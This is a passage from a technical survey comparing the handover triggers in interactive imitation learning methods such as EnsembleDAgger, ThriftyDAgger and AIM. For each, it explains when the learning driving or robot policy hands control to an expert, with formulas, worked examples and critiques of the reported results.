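These results are encouraging, but reward is a poor stand-in for infractions, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout. The experimenters tuned each method separately and gave the distance rule a limit of 0.6 on Half-Cheetah, twice DropoutDAgger's. Some of DropoutDAgger's extra safety may have come from its tighter limit.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced dropout with an ensemble and separated the two tests. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) sets out the rule, the learner acts only if

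|expert's action − ensemble's average action| ≤ Δ and standard deviation of the ensemble's actions ≤ σ

where Δ and σ are limits that the developer chooses. Suppose both limits are 1 degree and the expert steers 3 degrees. If five networks propose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 degrees, their average is exactly right, but their standard deviation is 1.4, so the expert keeps control. If all five propose 8 degrees, the standard deviation is zero, but the average is 5 degrees out and the expert again keeps control.

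Menda and colleagues report that their method was safer and learned better than other DAgger variants on an inverted pendulum and on Half-Cheetah. *HG-DAgger* describes their method as approximating risk with familiarity. Familiar situations are often less risky, but a fast overtaking manoeuvre can be familiar and still risky.

Both rules catch confident mistakes, but only because the expert has already supplied the right answer. That is easy when the expert is a program, but a human driver would have to steer at every moment, even when the learner is in control and driving well. This saves none of the driver's time and brings back the difficulties of random switching. If the driver is paying that much attention, the uncertainty estimate may not add much to their own judgement about when to take over.

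### How unfamiliar the situation is

A trigger can work without the expert's action or the learner's by measuring only how much the current situation differs from the training data. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) does this with two extra networks. The first has fixed random weights, so its output for each situation is arbitrary but never changes. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output on situations from the data set. It does this accurately for situations like those it trained on and badly for others, so the gap between the two outputs measures how novel a situation is.

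In RND-DAgger, the expert takes control when the gap exceeds a threshold and keeps it until the gap has stayed below the threshold for a set number of steps. This waiting period prevents rapid handovers that would give the expert no time to bring the car back to a stable position. The expert does nothing while the learner is in familiar situations.

Biré and colleagues compared the methods on a racing game, Half-Cheetah and a 3D maze. They used programs as the experts and did eight runs per method. The table gives the success of the final policy (the share of laps or mazes completed, or the reward for Half-Cheetah) and the number of handovers to the expert.

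| Method | Racing: success | Racing: handovers | Half-Cheetah: reward | Half-Cheetah: handovers | Maze: success | Maze: handovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.883 | none | 2,455 | none | 0.367 | none |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.952 | 18,391 | 2,489 | 13,883 | 0.626 | 2,871 |
| RND-DAgger | 0.944 | 368 | 2,490 | 708 | 0.717 | 1,214 |

The final policies were about equally good except in the maze, where RND-DAgger did better. The difference in handovers on the racing track is very large, but the novelty score may not be the main reason. RND-DAgger returned control there only after 30 familiar steps in a row, and EnsembleDAgger had no such rule. A minimum length for the expert's turns would be easy to add to any trigger. The measures also do not include crashes during collection.

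Another experiment on the racing task used a human expert to compare RND-DAgger with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and decides when to take over. The policies performed about equally well for the same amount of demonstration, but RND-DAgger took less of the person's time because the game could run at high speed until the novelty score rose. This saving does not apply to a real car, which cannot be sped up in the same way.

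Novelty and disagreement produce different mistakes. A new billboard beside a straight road makes the image unfamiliar, so a novelty trigger may call the expert unnecessarily even if every network in an ensemble would steer correctly. A learner that is too simple to copy the expert at a certain junction will keep failing there even after a hundred recordings of it have made the novelty score low.

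### The UAIL score

UAIL, the method of Cui and colleagues, uses dropout samples but does not compare them with the expert's action. Its score combines four measures of how inconsistent the samples are. The software first sorts the sampled steering values into bins. The fullest bin is the mode, which can serve as the steering command. If p is the share of samples in a bin, the measures are:

- Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when all samples fall in one bin and grows as they spread over more bins.
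- Variation ratio, VR = 1 − (share of samples in the mode).
- Temporal divergence, TD = Σ p log(p / q), where q is the same bin's share at the previous time step. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the analysis of DART, applied here to two successive sets of samples.
- Deviation from the mode, SD, the average distance between the samples and the mode.

The score for one time step is

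U = (TD × H × VR + λ × SD)²

where λ is a weight that keeps the two terms at a similar size. Cui and colleagues multiplied the first three measures because each was noisy when used alone. Squaring the total makes large values stand out: doubling the inconsistency quadruples the score.

For example, suppose that 20 samples fall into three neighbouring bins, 0.1 apart, with 14 in the mode, 4 in the next bin and 2 in the one after that. At the previous step the same bins held 18, 1 and 1. With natural logarithms and λ = 1:

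- H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.80
- VR = 1 − 14/20 = 0.30
- TD = 0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.05) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.17
- SD = (4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2) / 20 = 0.04

The product of the first three is about 0.041, so U ≈ (0.041 + 0.04)² ≈ 0.0066.

If all 20 samples fall in one bin, H, VR and SD are all zero. The temporal divergence may not be zero, but the formula multiplies it by zero, so the score is zero. This is the right result if the action is correct, but the score is also zero if the network steers towards a wall in all 20 samples. Unlike EnsembleDAgger, UAIL has no second test that would catch the mistake.

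Steady uncertainty also lowers the score. If the samples split 14, 4 and 2 again at the next step, TD is zero and so is the whole product. Only the deviation remains, so U falls to 0.04² = 0.0016, about a quarter of its previous value, although the learner is as unsure as before.

UAIL adds up the scores over a short window of recent steps and hands control to the expert when the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose the window is five steps long and the threshold is 0.02. Four steps at 0.0066 add up to 0.026 and trigger a handover. One step at 0.0066 followed by four at 0.0016 adds up to 0.013, which does not trigger one, and the sum then falls to 0.008 and stays there while the uncertainty is steady. The score responds better to uncertainty that is growing or changing, as when a car begins to drift, than to moderate uncertainty that has lasted several seconds.

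TD becomes infinite when a bin holds samples now but held none at the previous step, because q is then zero. With only 20 samples, this will happen often. An implementation can avoid it by adding a small amount to every bin, but the published formula includes no such correction, and the amount would affect the scores.

Otherwise the procedure follows DAgger, using a combined score for steering and throttle with throttle weighted at 0.6. UAIL does not need the expert's action to decide on a handover, but the human driver still has to steer the whole time to label every frame.

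### Testing the score as a warning of infractions

Cui and colleagues tested whether high scores precede infractions, separately from their experiment on gathering data with human drivers. They took an existing network by Codevilla and colleagues, trained on two hours of human driving in one town of the CARLA driving simulator, and ran it in a second town in familiar and unfamiliar weather. They counted collisions, crossing into the opposite lane and driving onto the kerb as infractions.

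They summarised the results with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. Each curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of events that the detector catches) against the false-positive rate (the share of uneventful moments that set it off) for every possible threshold. A good detector's curve rises steeply towards the top left, while one that fires at random produces a diagonal line.

A warning is useful only if it comes before the infraction, so the experimenters counted a warning as correct if it came fewer than 3, 5 or 10 time steps before one. At about 3 frames a second, these buffers last about 1, 1.7 and 3.3 seconds. The UAIL score predicted infractions better than the plain deviation of the steering or throttle samples did.

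A longer buffer makes any detector look better, because warnings that would have been false alarms now count as correct. Suppose a detector fires at random on 10% of steps, and an infraction counts as predicted if at least one warning falls within its buffer. The detector is credited with predicting 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of infractions with a buffer of 3 steps, 41% with 5 and 65% with 10, even though its warnings are unrelated to the infractions. A developer can check for this effect by scoring a random detector that fires equally often in the same way.

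The buffer also sets a maximum gap between warning and infraction, but no minimum. A warning one frame (a third of a second) before a collision counts as a success under all three buffers, though few drivers could take over and avoid the collision in that time. A test of whether the warnings can prevent infractions would have to exclude warnings that come too late for the expert to act.

The detector's measured performance also depends on the test routes. Cui and colleagues used only cases where the network already performed poorly, with at least one infraction across the trials. These cases provide plenty of infractions to predict but do not show how often the detector would fire in ordinary driving. Suppose it catches 80% of the steps that precede an infraction and fires on 10% of the others. If one step in ten precedes an infraction, about 47% of its warnings are correct. If only one in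 a thousand does, fewer than 1% of its warnings are correct, and the driver will soon stop taking them seriously.

Cui and colleagues also measured how the score changes with the surroundings, using 9,600 frames in each of five conditions. The median score averaged 0.788 in the training town and 0.820 in the new one, a rise of 4%. In the training town, in familiar weather and without other traffic, the median was 0.694 for following the road and 0.868 for turning right, a difference of 25%. These medians suggest that a single threshold would respond more to the manoeuvre than to whether the car was somewhere new, although a trigger depends on the highest scores, which may behave differently. The ROC curves also differed by manoeuvre, and they conclude that each manoeuvre would need its own threshold.

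### Why thresholds drift

A developer can choose a threshold from an ROC curve by deciding how many false alarms to accept in return for catching more infractions. However, the curve describes only the network it was measured on, and scores usually fall after the expert labels the highest-scoring situations and the developer retrains the network. A fixed threshold then produces fewer questions, which is appropriate if the learner has stopped making mistakes. But if the scores fell only because the networks now agree more closely, the threshold will miss more mistakes.

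Thresholds do not transfer well between tasks either. When Firouzkouhi and colleagues tuned EnsembleDAgger on three simulated robots, the best limit on the ensemble's disagreement ranged from 0.01 to 0.1. Judah and colleagues tested an earlier method that sets its threshold automatically and found that the result depended heavily on the data the learner started with.

Biré and colleagues dealt with drift by resetting the threshold before each session to a multiple of the average score on the training data. A multiple of 2 worked best for RND-DAgger in all three tasks, which is some evidence that relative thresholds transfer better. But the average score doesn't show how often the learner fails at that score.

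Another option is to fix the share of steps on which the expert helps. ThriftyDAgger, which combines an ensemble with an estimate of the chance of success, aims for such a target. A fixed target makes the expert's workload predictable but doesn't adjust to the learner's ability. If the learner would fail on 30% of its actions and the expert can answer on only 10%, at least 20% of actions fail without help, however good the score is. Once the learner rarely fails, the same target wastes the expert's time.

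### Using the learner's successes and failures

*ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold from the robot's record of successes and failures. When the robot's uncertainty is high, it shows a human teacher the action it plans, such as where to pick up a bolt and where to put it. The teacher can approve the plan, demonstrate a better one, or mark the plan as a correct action for a different instruction. Each answer shows whether the robot would have succeeded at that level of uncertainty.

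The developer chooses a target, such as a sensitivity of 0.9. Sensitivity here is the share of the learner's bad plans that the teacher gets to see before the robot acts. The software then finds a threshold to match:

1. It takes a window of recent decisions that contains a minimum number of known failures (15 in the simulated robot tests).
2. It fits a straight line to the uncertainty scores over successive rounds and shifts the older scores to the level expected now. This is the correction for drift.
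3. From the plans the teacher has judged, it fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of failure at each level of uncertainty.
4. For the plans the teacher did not see, it draws a success or failure at random with the probability on that curve.
5. It picks the threshold that meets the target, repeats the random draws several times and takes the median.

If the teacher only ever saw uncertain plans, the software would learn nothing about confident mistakes. It therefore sends some plans to the teacher at random, whatever their scores. These random questions also catch some failures, so the threshold itself can be a little less strict:

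total sensitivity = s + r × (1 − s)

where s is the sensitivity of the threshold alone and r is the share of random questions. With r = 0.2 and a target of 0.9, the threshold needs to catch 87.5% of failures, and the random questions catch a fifth of the remaining 12.5%.

In the first test, on classifying handwritten digits, the method stayed close to all nine targets from 0.1 to 0.9 for sensitivity and two other measures, over ten repetitions. This test involved no covariate shift, because classifying one digit does not affect which digit comes next. The method also held a sensitivity of 0.9 in four simulated pick-and-place tasks, and it tracked its target while a real robot arm learned from 150 demonstrations to insert bolts into a model engine. The arm and teacher together kept a high success rate while the learner still performed poorly.

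In the simulated tasks, ASkDAgger matched or beat SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger with fewer demonstrations from the teacher. The threshold does not explain all of this reduction, because a baseline with the same threshold method but without approved and relabelled plans needed many more demonstrations than ASkDAgger. Approving a good plan is often quicker than demonstrating one, and this helps however the software sets the threshold. ASkDAgger also concentrates its training on recent failures where the learner's uncertainty was low, which are the mistakes an uncertainty trigger is most likely to miss next time.

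A sensitivity target has a clear meaning, but the remaining risk depends on how often the learner would fail. If it would fail on 30% of its actions, a sensitivity of 0.9 lets 3% of all actions fail undetected, compared with 0.5% if it would fail on 5%. The target is also an average over all failures, so the system could meet it by catching every misplaced bolt and missing every collision, as long as collisions were rare.

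The method works only if a person has time to inspect a plan before the robot carries it out. Luijkx and colleagues designed it for choices such as what to grasp, and say that it does not extend to tasks that need rapid feedback. A learner that adjusts a car's steering ten times a second would need a different way to find out whether its actions were acceptable.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

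Conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking scores from a calibration sample, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. Firouzkouhi and colleagues used it to decide which situations an expert should label. Their novelty score is the distance from the current situation to the fifth-nearest one in the expert's data, so it needs no extra network.

To calibrate the threshold, they run the first cloned policy for some episodes, score every situation it visits and sort the scores from smallest to largest. For N scores and a chosen number α between 0 and 1, the threshold is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 scores and α = 0.1, that is the 900th smallest. If a new situation is exchangeable with the calibration ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 situations is equally likely, its score has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the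 threshold. The expert would then label at most about 10% of situations.

After calibration, the threshold stays fixed. The learner completes an episode, then the expert labels the situations whose scores exceeded the threshold, and the developer retrains the policy. Firouzkouhi and colleagues considered recalibrating after each round but found that this kept the share of situations the learner asks about roughly constant, because a fixed percentage of the latest scores always lies above the new threshold. With a fixed threshold, the learner asks fewer questions as the data cover more situations.

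They tested the method on a double pendulum, a robot arm that pushes a cylinder, and Hopper, with 25 runs of each. The table gives the number of labels each method used as a percentage of DAgger's.

| Task | α | Conformal threshold | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double pendulum | 0.93 | 3.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Pushing arm | 0.93 | 28.3% | 54.2% | 64.5% |
| Hopper | 0.95 | 36.7% | 86.2% | 27.6% |

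The conformal method reached the expert's level in every run on the pendulum and the arm, and in 24 of 25 runs on Hopper. It saved many labels on the first two tasks, but ThriftyDAgger used fewer on Hopper. The Hopper expert often fell after a few hops, so its data included failures, and a situation could be familiar even if the expert had handled it badly.

With α at 0.93, the expert should label up to about 93% of situations, but the actual figures were 3.4% and 28.3%, because α describes the first policy and the first data set, and both soon change. Raising α makes the method request more labels, but its value does not predict how many. On the pushing task, every run with α of 0.91 or more reached the expert's level, whereas many runs with lower values such as 0.5 fell short.

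Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not strictly apply during training. The policy changes after every round, and successive situations in a run resemble each other, so the new situations are not exchangeable with the calibration sample. Even if they were, the guarantee would limit only how often the expert has to answer, not how often the learner acts wrongly in situations below the threshold. The method also gives no protection during collection, because the learner finishes each episode alone before the expert sees any of it.

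A conformal guarantee about danger would need a calibration sample of dangerous events. Suppose a developer records the highest score in the few seconds before each of 19 infractions and sets the threshold just below the smallest of these. If the next infraction is exchangeable with those 19, the chance that the score exceeds the threshold in the few seconds before it is at least 19 in 20, or 95%. A 99% chance would require 99 infractions. The developer would have to collect them in a simulator or let them happen on the road. Retraining the policy would also change the scores and make the sample out of date.

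## Other ways to decide when the expert takes over

To prevent infractions, a developer needs to know whether the learner will commit one if it keeps control. An uncertainty score does not measure this directly, because uncertainty and danger often occur together but either can occur without the other.

| | The learner's networks disagree | The learner's networks agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **An infraction is likely** | Roadworks block the lane, and the networks steer different ways around them. The trigger rightly calls the expert. | The car ahead cuts in sharply, and every network holds its speed. The trigger stays silent and the car may crash. |
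| **An infraction is unlikely** | A red light is far ahead, and some networks brake now while others would brake a second later. The trigger calls the expert for nothing. | The road is straight and empty. The learner drives on, as it should. |

Lowering the threshold causes more needless handovers at distant red lights and may still not trigger a handover when the car cuts in. Several methods therefore base the trigger on a more direct measure of danger.

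### Predicting disagreement with the expert

EnsembleDAgger needs the expert's action at every moment. SafeDAgger (2017) instead predicts whether the learner's action is close to the expert's. Zhang and Cho describe it in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* as follows.

1. The expert drives, and supervised learning fits a first driving policy to the recordings.
2. Software compares the policy's steering with the expert's on recorded images, including some that the policy did not train on. It marks an image "safe" if the squared difference is at most 0.0025, which is a difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.
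3. A small classifier learns to predict the mark from the driving network's internal features.
4. The learner drives while the classifier predicts "safe", and the expert drives otherwise. Only the images classed as unsafe join the training data, with the expert's actions as labels.
5. Both the policy and the classifier train again, and the procedure returns to step 4.

Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator with up to 40 other cars. About a fifth of the initial images counted as unsafe. They report that a policy trained only on demonstrations drove the test tracks perfectly when the classifier could hand control to the expert, which drove 7% of the time without traffic and 11% with it. After three rounds, the learner also drove perfectly alone. Ordinary DAgger learned more slowly and needed up to 39 times as many labels in a round.

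The shared-control result is useful evidence about safety during collection, because the experimenters measured collision damage and whether the car left the track. But the expert was a program that could take over instantly. The safety labels also ignored braking, so a learner that steered correctly but didn't brake for a stationary car would be labelled safe, and the classifier would learn to let it drive.

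The classifier is also a network trained on limited data, so it too can make confident mistakes. Zhang and Cho argue that its task is easier than the driving policy's, since it might only need to tell a crowded road from an empty one. That is plausible, but whether a road is crowded only roughly predicts which steering errors lead to a crash.

### When to give control back

SafeDAgger uses the same classifier to decide when the expert takes control and when the learner gets it back. If the limit is 5 degrees and the predicted difference between the learner's and expert's steering goes 4, 6, 4, 6, control passes between them at every step, which is as hard on a human driver as random switching.

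*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate, stricter threshold for returning control to the learner. If the expert takes over at 5 degrees and returns control only below 2, the sequence above produces a single handover. While the expert is driving, the software can compare the expert's actual action with the learner's proposal, so the decision to return control no longer relies on a prediction. LazyDAgger also adds noise to the expert's actions, as DART does, so that each intervention covers more situations.

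Hoque and colleagues measure the expert's burden as

burden = L × number of switches + number of expert actions

where L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Each intervention needs two switches, one in each direction. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20L + 20, whereas two interventions of ten actions cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40, although the expert performs 20 actions either way.

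On three simulated walking robots, LazyDAgger made 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. In a test on a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded cloth, a person helped but the policy was not trained further. The robot completed 8 of 10 trials with LazyDAgger's rule (21 switches and 43 human actions) and 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger's (53 switches and 34 human actions). Short interventions often ended before the person had got the cloth past the difficult stage.

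In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot's action was far from the expert's, but the classifier never gave the expert control. A better rule for returning control to the robot cannot prevent this, because it only applies once the expert has control.

### Adding the chance of failure

Even when a disagreement is predicted correctly, how dangerous it is may depend on where it happens. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth, where small deviations matter. This situation may also be very familiar to the robot, so a novelty score would not reveal the danger.

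ThriftyDAgger therefore calls the expert if either of two scores is too high. The novelty score is the variance of an ensemble's actions. The risk score is

risk = 1 − estimated chance that the learner will reach the goal

where the estimate gives less weight to goals further in the future. A separate network learns this estimate from recorded steps and from whether they reached the goal. Its predictions deserve little trust far from the training data, so novelty triggers a handover whatever the risk score is.

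If the developer wants the expert to help on 1% of steps, the software sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of the situations the robot has already visited score above each one. Either score can trigger a handover, so the total can approach 2%. In a simulated test, novelty triggered handovers on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The expert returns control only when the robot's action is close to the expert's and the risk is below its median.

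In that test, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, with a person helping through a keyboard. The table shows how well the final policies performed without help and how many actions the person contributed per successful training episode.

| Method | Successes in 100 trials | Human actions per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | none |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 19.8 |
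| LazyDAgger | 48 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger (a person decides when to take over) | 57 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy but also received the most expert help, so its lead over HG-DAgger may come partly from having more data. The version without novelty received nearly as much help and still did much worse, which suggests that the timing of the help mattered too.

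The risk score measures only how likely the robot is to finish the task. It does not distinguish a ring wedged against the cylinder from an arm that hits a bystander, because both count as failures to reach the goal. A developer could train the same kind of network to predict collisions, but the network would need examples of them.

### Staying close to the expert's path

TubeDAgger needs neither a classifier nor a risk estimate. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, use a method from the verification of control systems to draw a "reach-tube" around the expert's behaviour before training starts. For each time step t, the tube is an ellipsoid meant to contain, with a chosen probability, every situation the expert could reach by then. The expert takes over when

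distance from the tube's centre at time t > β₊ × the tube's radius at time t

and returns control when the distance falls below a smaller multiple, β₋. The distance calculation allows for the ellipsoid being wider in some directions than in others. The learner can choose different actions from the expert's as long as it stays inside the tube.

In tests on four simulated robots, with programs as the experts, TubeDAgger's final policies earned about as much reward as LazyDAgger's and EnsembleDAgger's on two robots, more on a double pendulum, and less on Half-Cheetah (9,135 against 10,197 and 10,790). The paper gives two sets of switch counts that disagree, such as 84 and 30.5 for Half-Cheetah, but in both sets TubeDAgger made the fewest switches, or tied for the fewest, on every robot.

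The choice of thresholds affected performance, although Lemmel and colleagues present the method as needing no tuning for each task. When the expert took over at the edge of the tube, raising the return threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 of the radius cut the reward on a simple pendulum from 1,000 to 511. They also warn that a narrow tube gives the expert nearly all the control, which amounts to behaviour cloning, and that a wide one ends the expert's help too early.

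Using the tube also requires knowing which moment of the expert's run the learner has reached. A car that waits at a junction ten seconds longer than the expert did is in a safe place, but it is far from the tube's position for that moment. Being inside the tube does not guarantee safety either. If the expert passes a bollard sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, an ellipsoid that contains both paths also contains the bollard. Lemmel and colleagues suggest optionally checking whether the tube overlaps known unsafe situations and collecting more demonstrations if it does, but more demonstrations on both sides of the bollard would still leave it inside the ellipsoid.

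### Letting a person decide

A person watching the car can judge danger directly and may see things that the learner's sensors miss. *HG-DAgger*, first published in 2018, lets that person decide when to take over and when to return control. The learner drives until the person sees it entering an unsafe situation, then the person takes over and steers back to safety. The method records labels only while the person is driving, which avoids the distorted labels that random switching can produce.

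The experimenters tested this on a one-way, two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres. Each method began with the same policy, trained on 10,000 expert labels, and collected up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger's policy learned faster and more steadily than the DAgger and behaviour cloning policies, measured by collisions and road departures per metre. DAgger's policy became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner had more control. The experimenters suggest that the human driver felt a lag in the controls and therefore gave worse labels.

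The HG-DAgger paper also reports experiments on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a second person as safety driver. Each final policy drove roughly a kilometre. Behaviour cloning had 1 collision and 6 road departures, DAgger had 1 of each, and HG-DAgger had none. The paper says this is too little driving for firm conclusions.

HG-DAgger also uses the person's takeovers to set a threshold for an automatic score. The learner is an ensemble of networks, and the score measures how much they disagree. The threshold is the average score at the last quarter of takeovers, which come from the best-trained policies. In simulation, runs that started above this threshold had about 7.5 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.6 for runs that started below it.

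So disagreement does help identify danger, but the threshold would make a weak trigger. Because it is an average, many of the human takeovers used to calculate it, perhaps about half, must have happened at lower values. In those cases, the trigger would not yet have fired when the person intervened. And 0.6 collisions per kilometre is still far too many for situations classed as safe.

### AIM, a trigger that learns from corrections

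AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism) is designed to learn when an expert would intervene. Cai, Peng and Zhou train a network to give each pair of situation and action a score Q in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025). A high score means that the expert would probably take over. The procedure has six steps.

1. For the first one or two runs, the expert watches the learner and intervenes as in HG-DAgger.
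2. The software takes each situation in which the expert acted and asks the current learner for its own action there. It trains the score towards −1 for the expert's action, and towards +1 for the learner's action if the squared difference between the two exceeds a limit ε.
3. A second training objective carries scores backwards in time. The score for one step should be 0.99 times the highest score available at the next step.
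4. The software sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for situations the learner has visited while in control.
5. The learner drives until its score exceeds the threshold, and then the expert takes over. The expert returns control when the squared difference between their actions is no more than ε, which is the average squared difference over the expert's data.
6. The policy, the score and the threshold all update as new data arrive.

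Step 2 minimises the loss

average of (Q(s, expert's action) + 1)² + average of f × (Q(s, learner's action) − 1)²

where s is a situation from the expert's data, and f is 1 if the learner's action is too far from the expert's and 0 otherwise. Unlike an ensemble's disagreement, this score does not fall just because a situation has become familiar. Training continues to push it towards +1 until the learner's action changes.

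Step 3 is meant to let the trigger's score rise before the learner does anything wrong. If the score is +1 ten steps from now, the target for the current step is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Requests become rarer as the learner improves, even though the percentile in step 4 seems to fix their rate at 5%. The software compares new situations with everything the learner has visited, including its early mistakes, and over time fewer new situations score as high as those mistakes did. On a simple test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM asked for help only near the obstacles after 2,000 steps and not at all after 4,000, when ThriftyDAgger was still asking at the obstacles.

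AIM learns high scores only from situations where the expert has acted and from the steps that lead to them, so its score may not be high in an entirely new situation. A novelty test like ThriftyDAgger's would cover that gap, but AIM does not include one.

#### The violation that ensemble variance missed

Cai and colleagues illustrate the difference with two runs in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. In the first, with a poorly trained learner, the car in front suddenly turns right. The expert judges that intervention is needed, and AIM's score also indicates this, but the variance of the ensemble's actions stays below its threshold and a safety violation follows. In the second run, a well-trained learner handles a curve correctly, but the variance is high enough to trigger a request for the expert.

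These examples show one confident mistake and one harmless uncertainty. The experimenters picked the runs, so the examples don't show how often such cases occur. The plotted scores are also averages over 20 steps, which could hide a brief rise in variance just before the violation.

#### Results in MetaDrive

In the main experiment, each method could involve the expert for 2,000 steps. The learners were trained on 50 road maps and tested on 50 others, with random traffic. The table gives averages over five training runs, and success means the car reached its destination.

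| Method | Steps with expert actions | Total steps | Success rate of final policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |

The expert succeeded 84% of the time, so AIM's learner came close to the best that could be expected from imitation. AIM also did best in a second task, in which a simulated agent had to find its way through several rooms. AIM's learner succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger's.

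The size of AIM's lead in MetaDrive is harder to interpret. The expert was a neural network rather than a person. The reported results use the best version of the policy from each training run rather than the last, which tends to inflate every method's results. Total driving ranged from 2,000 to 9,500 steps, and HG-DAgger received less than half as many expert actions as AIM because time spent watching counted against its budget.

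The baselines may also have been weaker than necessary. In this experiment, EnsembleDAgger called the expert based on variance alone, without the original method's second test, which compares the learner's action with the expert's. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate used a discount of 0.99 per step. If it otherwise followed the original definition, a learner certain to arrive in 100 steps would have a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, and one certain to arrive in 10 steps would have a risk of about 0.10, so the trigger would depend partly on the distance left to drive.

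A test with parts of AIM removed is more informative about why it works. Without the objective that carries scores backwards in time, AIM's success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.57, about the same as the other triggers', so learning from the expert's corrections was apparently not enough without looking ahead.

Cai and colleagues also looked at moments when the expert braked or steered hard, which they treat as critical for safety. During training, AIM's learner disagreed with the expert in a smaller share of these moments than EnsembleDAgger's and ThriftyDAgger's learners did. This is encouraging for safety during collection, but disagreement doesn't always lead to a crash, since a learner can avoid one by steering when the expert would have braked.

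### Choosing the scenario instead of the moment

All of these triggers activate only when the learner runs into difficulty. In a simulator, a developer can create difficult situations deliberately. *Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning* (Shah, DeCastro and colleagues, 2023) chooses which scenarios an expert should demonstrate by checking which rules the expert and the learner break.

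The developer writes down a few rules that software can check. For a simulated junction, Shah and colleagues used three: do not collide, do not stop, and do not brake hard. A run can keep or break each rule, so there are 2³ = 8 possible outcomes. The software searches for traffic conditions that lead the learner to each outcome, including the rare ones. It then favours conditions similar to those in which the learner's outcome differed from the expert's in the previous round. The weight for each outcome is

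weight = 1 − (number of cases where both had this outcome) / (number of cases where either did)

Suppose the expert kept every rule in 10 cases, and the learner kept every rule in 8 of those cases and no others. The weight for that outcome is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. If only the learner collided without braking hard, that outcome has a weight of 1. The expert then drives complete demonstrations in the chosen conditions, and the learner trains on those demonstrations.

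In the CARLA simulator, the method imitated rare outcomes much better than random scenario sampling. One expert, a network trained on two hours of human driving, sometimes braked hard and collided without stopping. The method's learner reproduced this outcome in 45% of 20 test cases, whereas learners trained on randomly sampled scenarios never did. In ordinary cases where the expert broke no rules, the two approaches were about equal, at 94% and 95%.

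A high score here means that the learner collides when the expert does. Shah and colleagues intended this because they wanted to model drivers such as students, including their mistakes. To train a safer policy, a developer would have to keep only scenarios where the expert obeys the rule and the learner breaks it. During the search, the learner would still crash only in simulation, and no handover would be necessary. But the method cannot find hazards that the simulator does not model or that no rule describes.

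### Reaction time, awareness and fatigue

A trigger on a real road has to fire early enough for a person to respond:

warning time ≥ time to react + time to complete the manoeuvre

Suppose a driver needs 2 seconds to take the wheel and understand the situation, and then 1.5 seconds to brake. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 49 metres in those 3.5 seconds. Zhang and Cho trained one version of SafeDAgger to predict disagreement a second ahead and report a similar trend in its results. For this driver, that warning would come 2.5 seconds too late. Experiments that use a program as the expert don't reveal this problem, because a program needs no time to react.

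LazyDAgger assumes that the task can pause until the person is ready. This is reasonable for folding cloth, but a car that stops in moving traffic may cause the collision that the trigger was meant to prevent. Even a human who is already watching can be too slow, and *HG-DAgger* states that its method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger.

Late reactions also affect the data, because a recorder that starts only when the person takes over misses the earlier steps that led to the trouble. *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment* (Bi, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) addressed this on a small robot car that drove among pedestrians at about walking pace. The software stores the learner's last few actions. When the person intervenes, it measures the difference between the learner's action and the person's, and uses this to correct the stored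 actions. A correction that varied linearly over the stored actions worked best of the three types tested. The corrected actions may teach the next policy to act sooner, but they are estimates of what the person would have done, and they come too late to help with the current emergency.

A driver who was doing something else also has to work out how fast the car is going, what is around it and why the trigger fired. The driver's first actions may therefore be poor, and the recorder stores them as expert labels for the situations the learner finds hardest. Longer interventions give the driver more time to recover from a bad start, which is another reason to use LazyDAgger's strict return rule.

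A driver who watches continuously avoids some of this, but watching is tiring and gets duller as the learner improves. By the time mistakes are rare, the driver may no longer be paying enough attention to catch them. An automatic trigger removes this fatigue only if it misses so few mistakes that no driver has to watch.

### Human or automatic triggers

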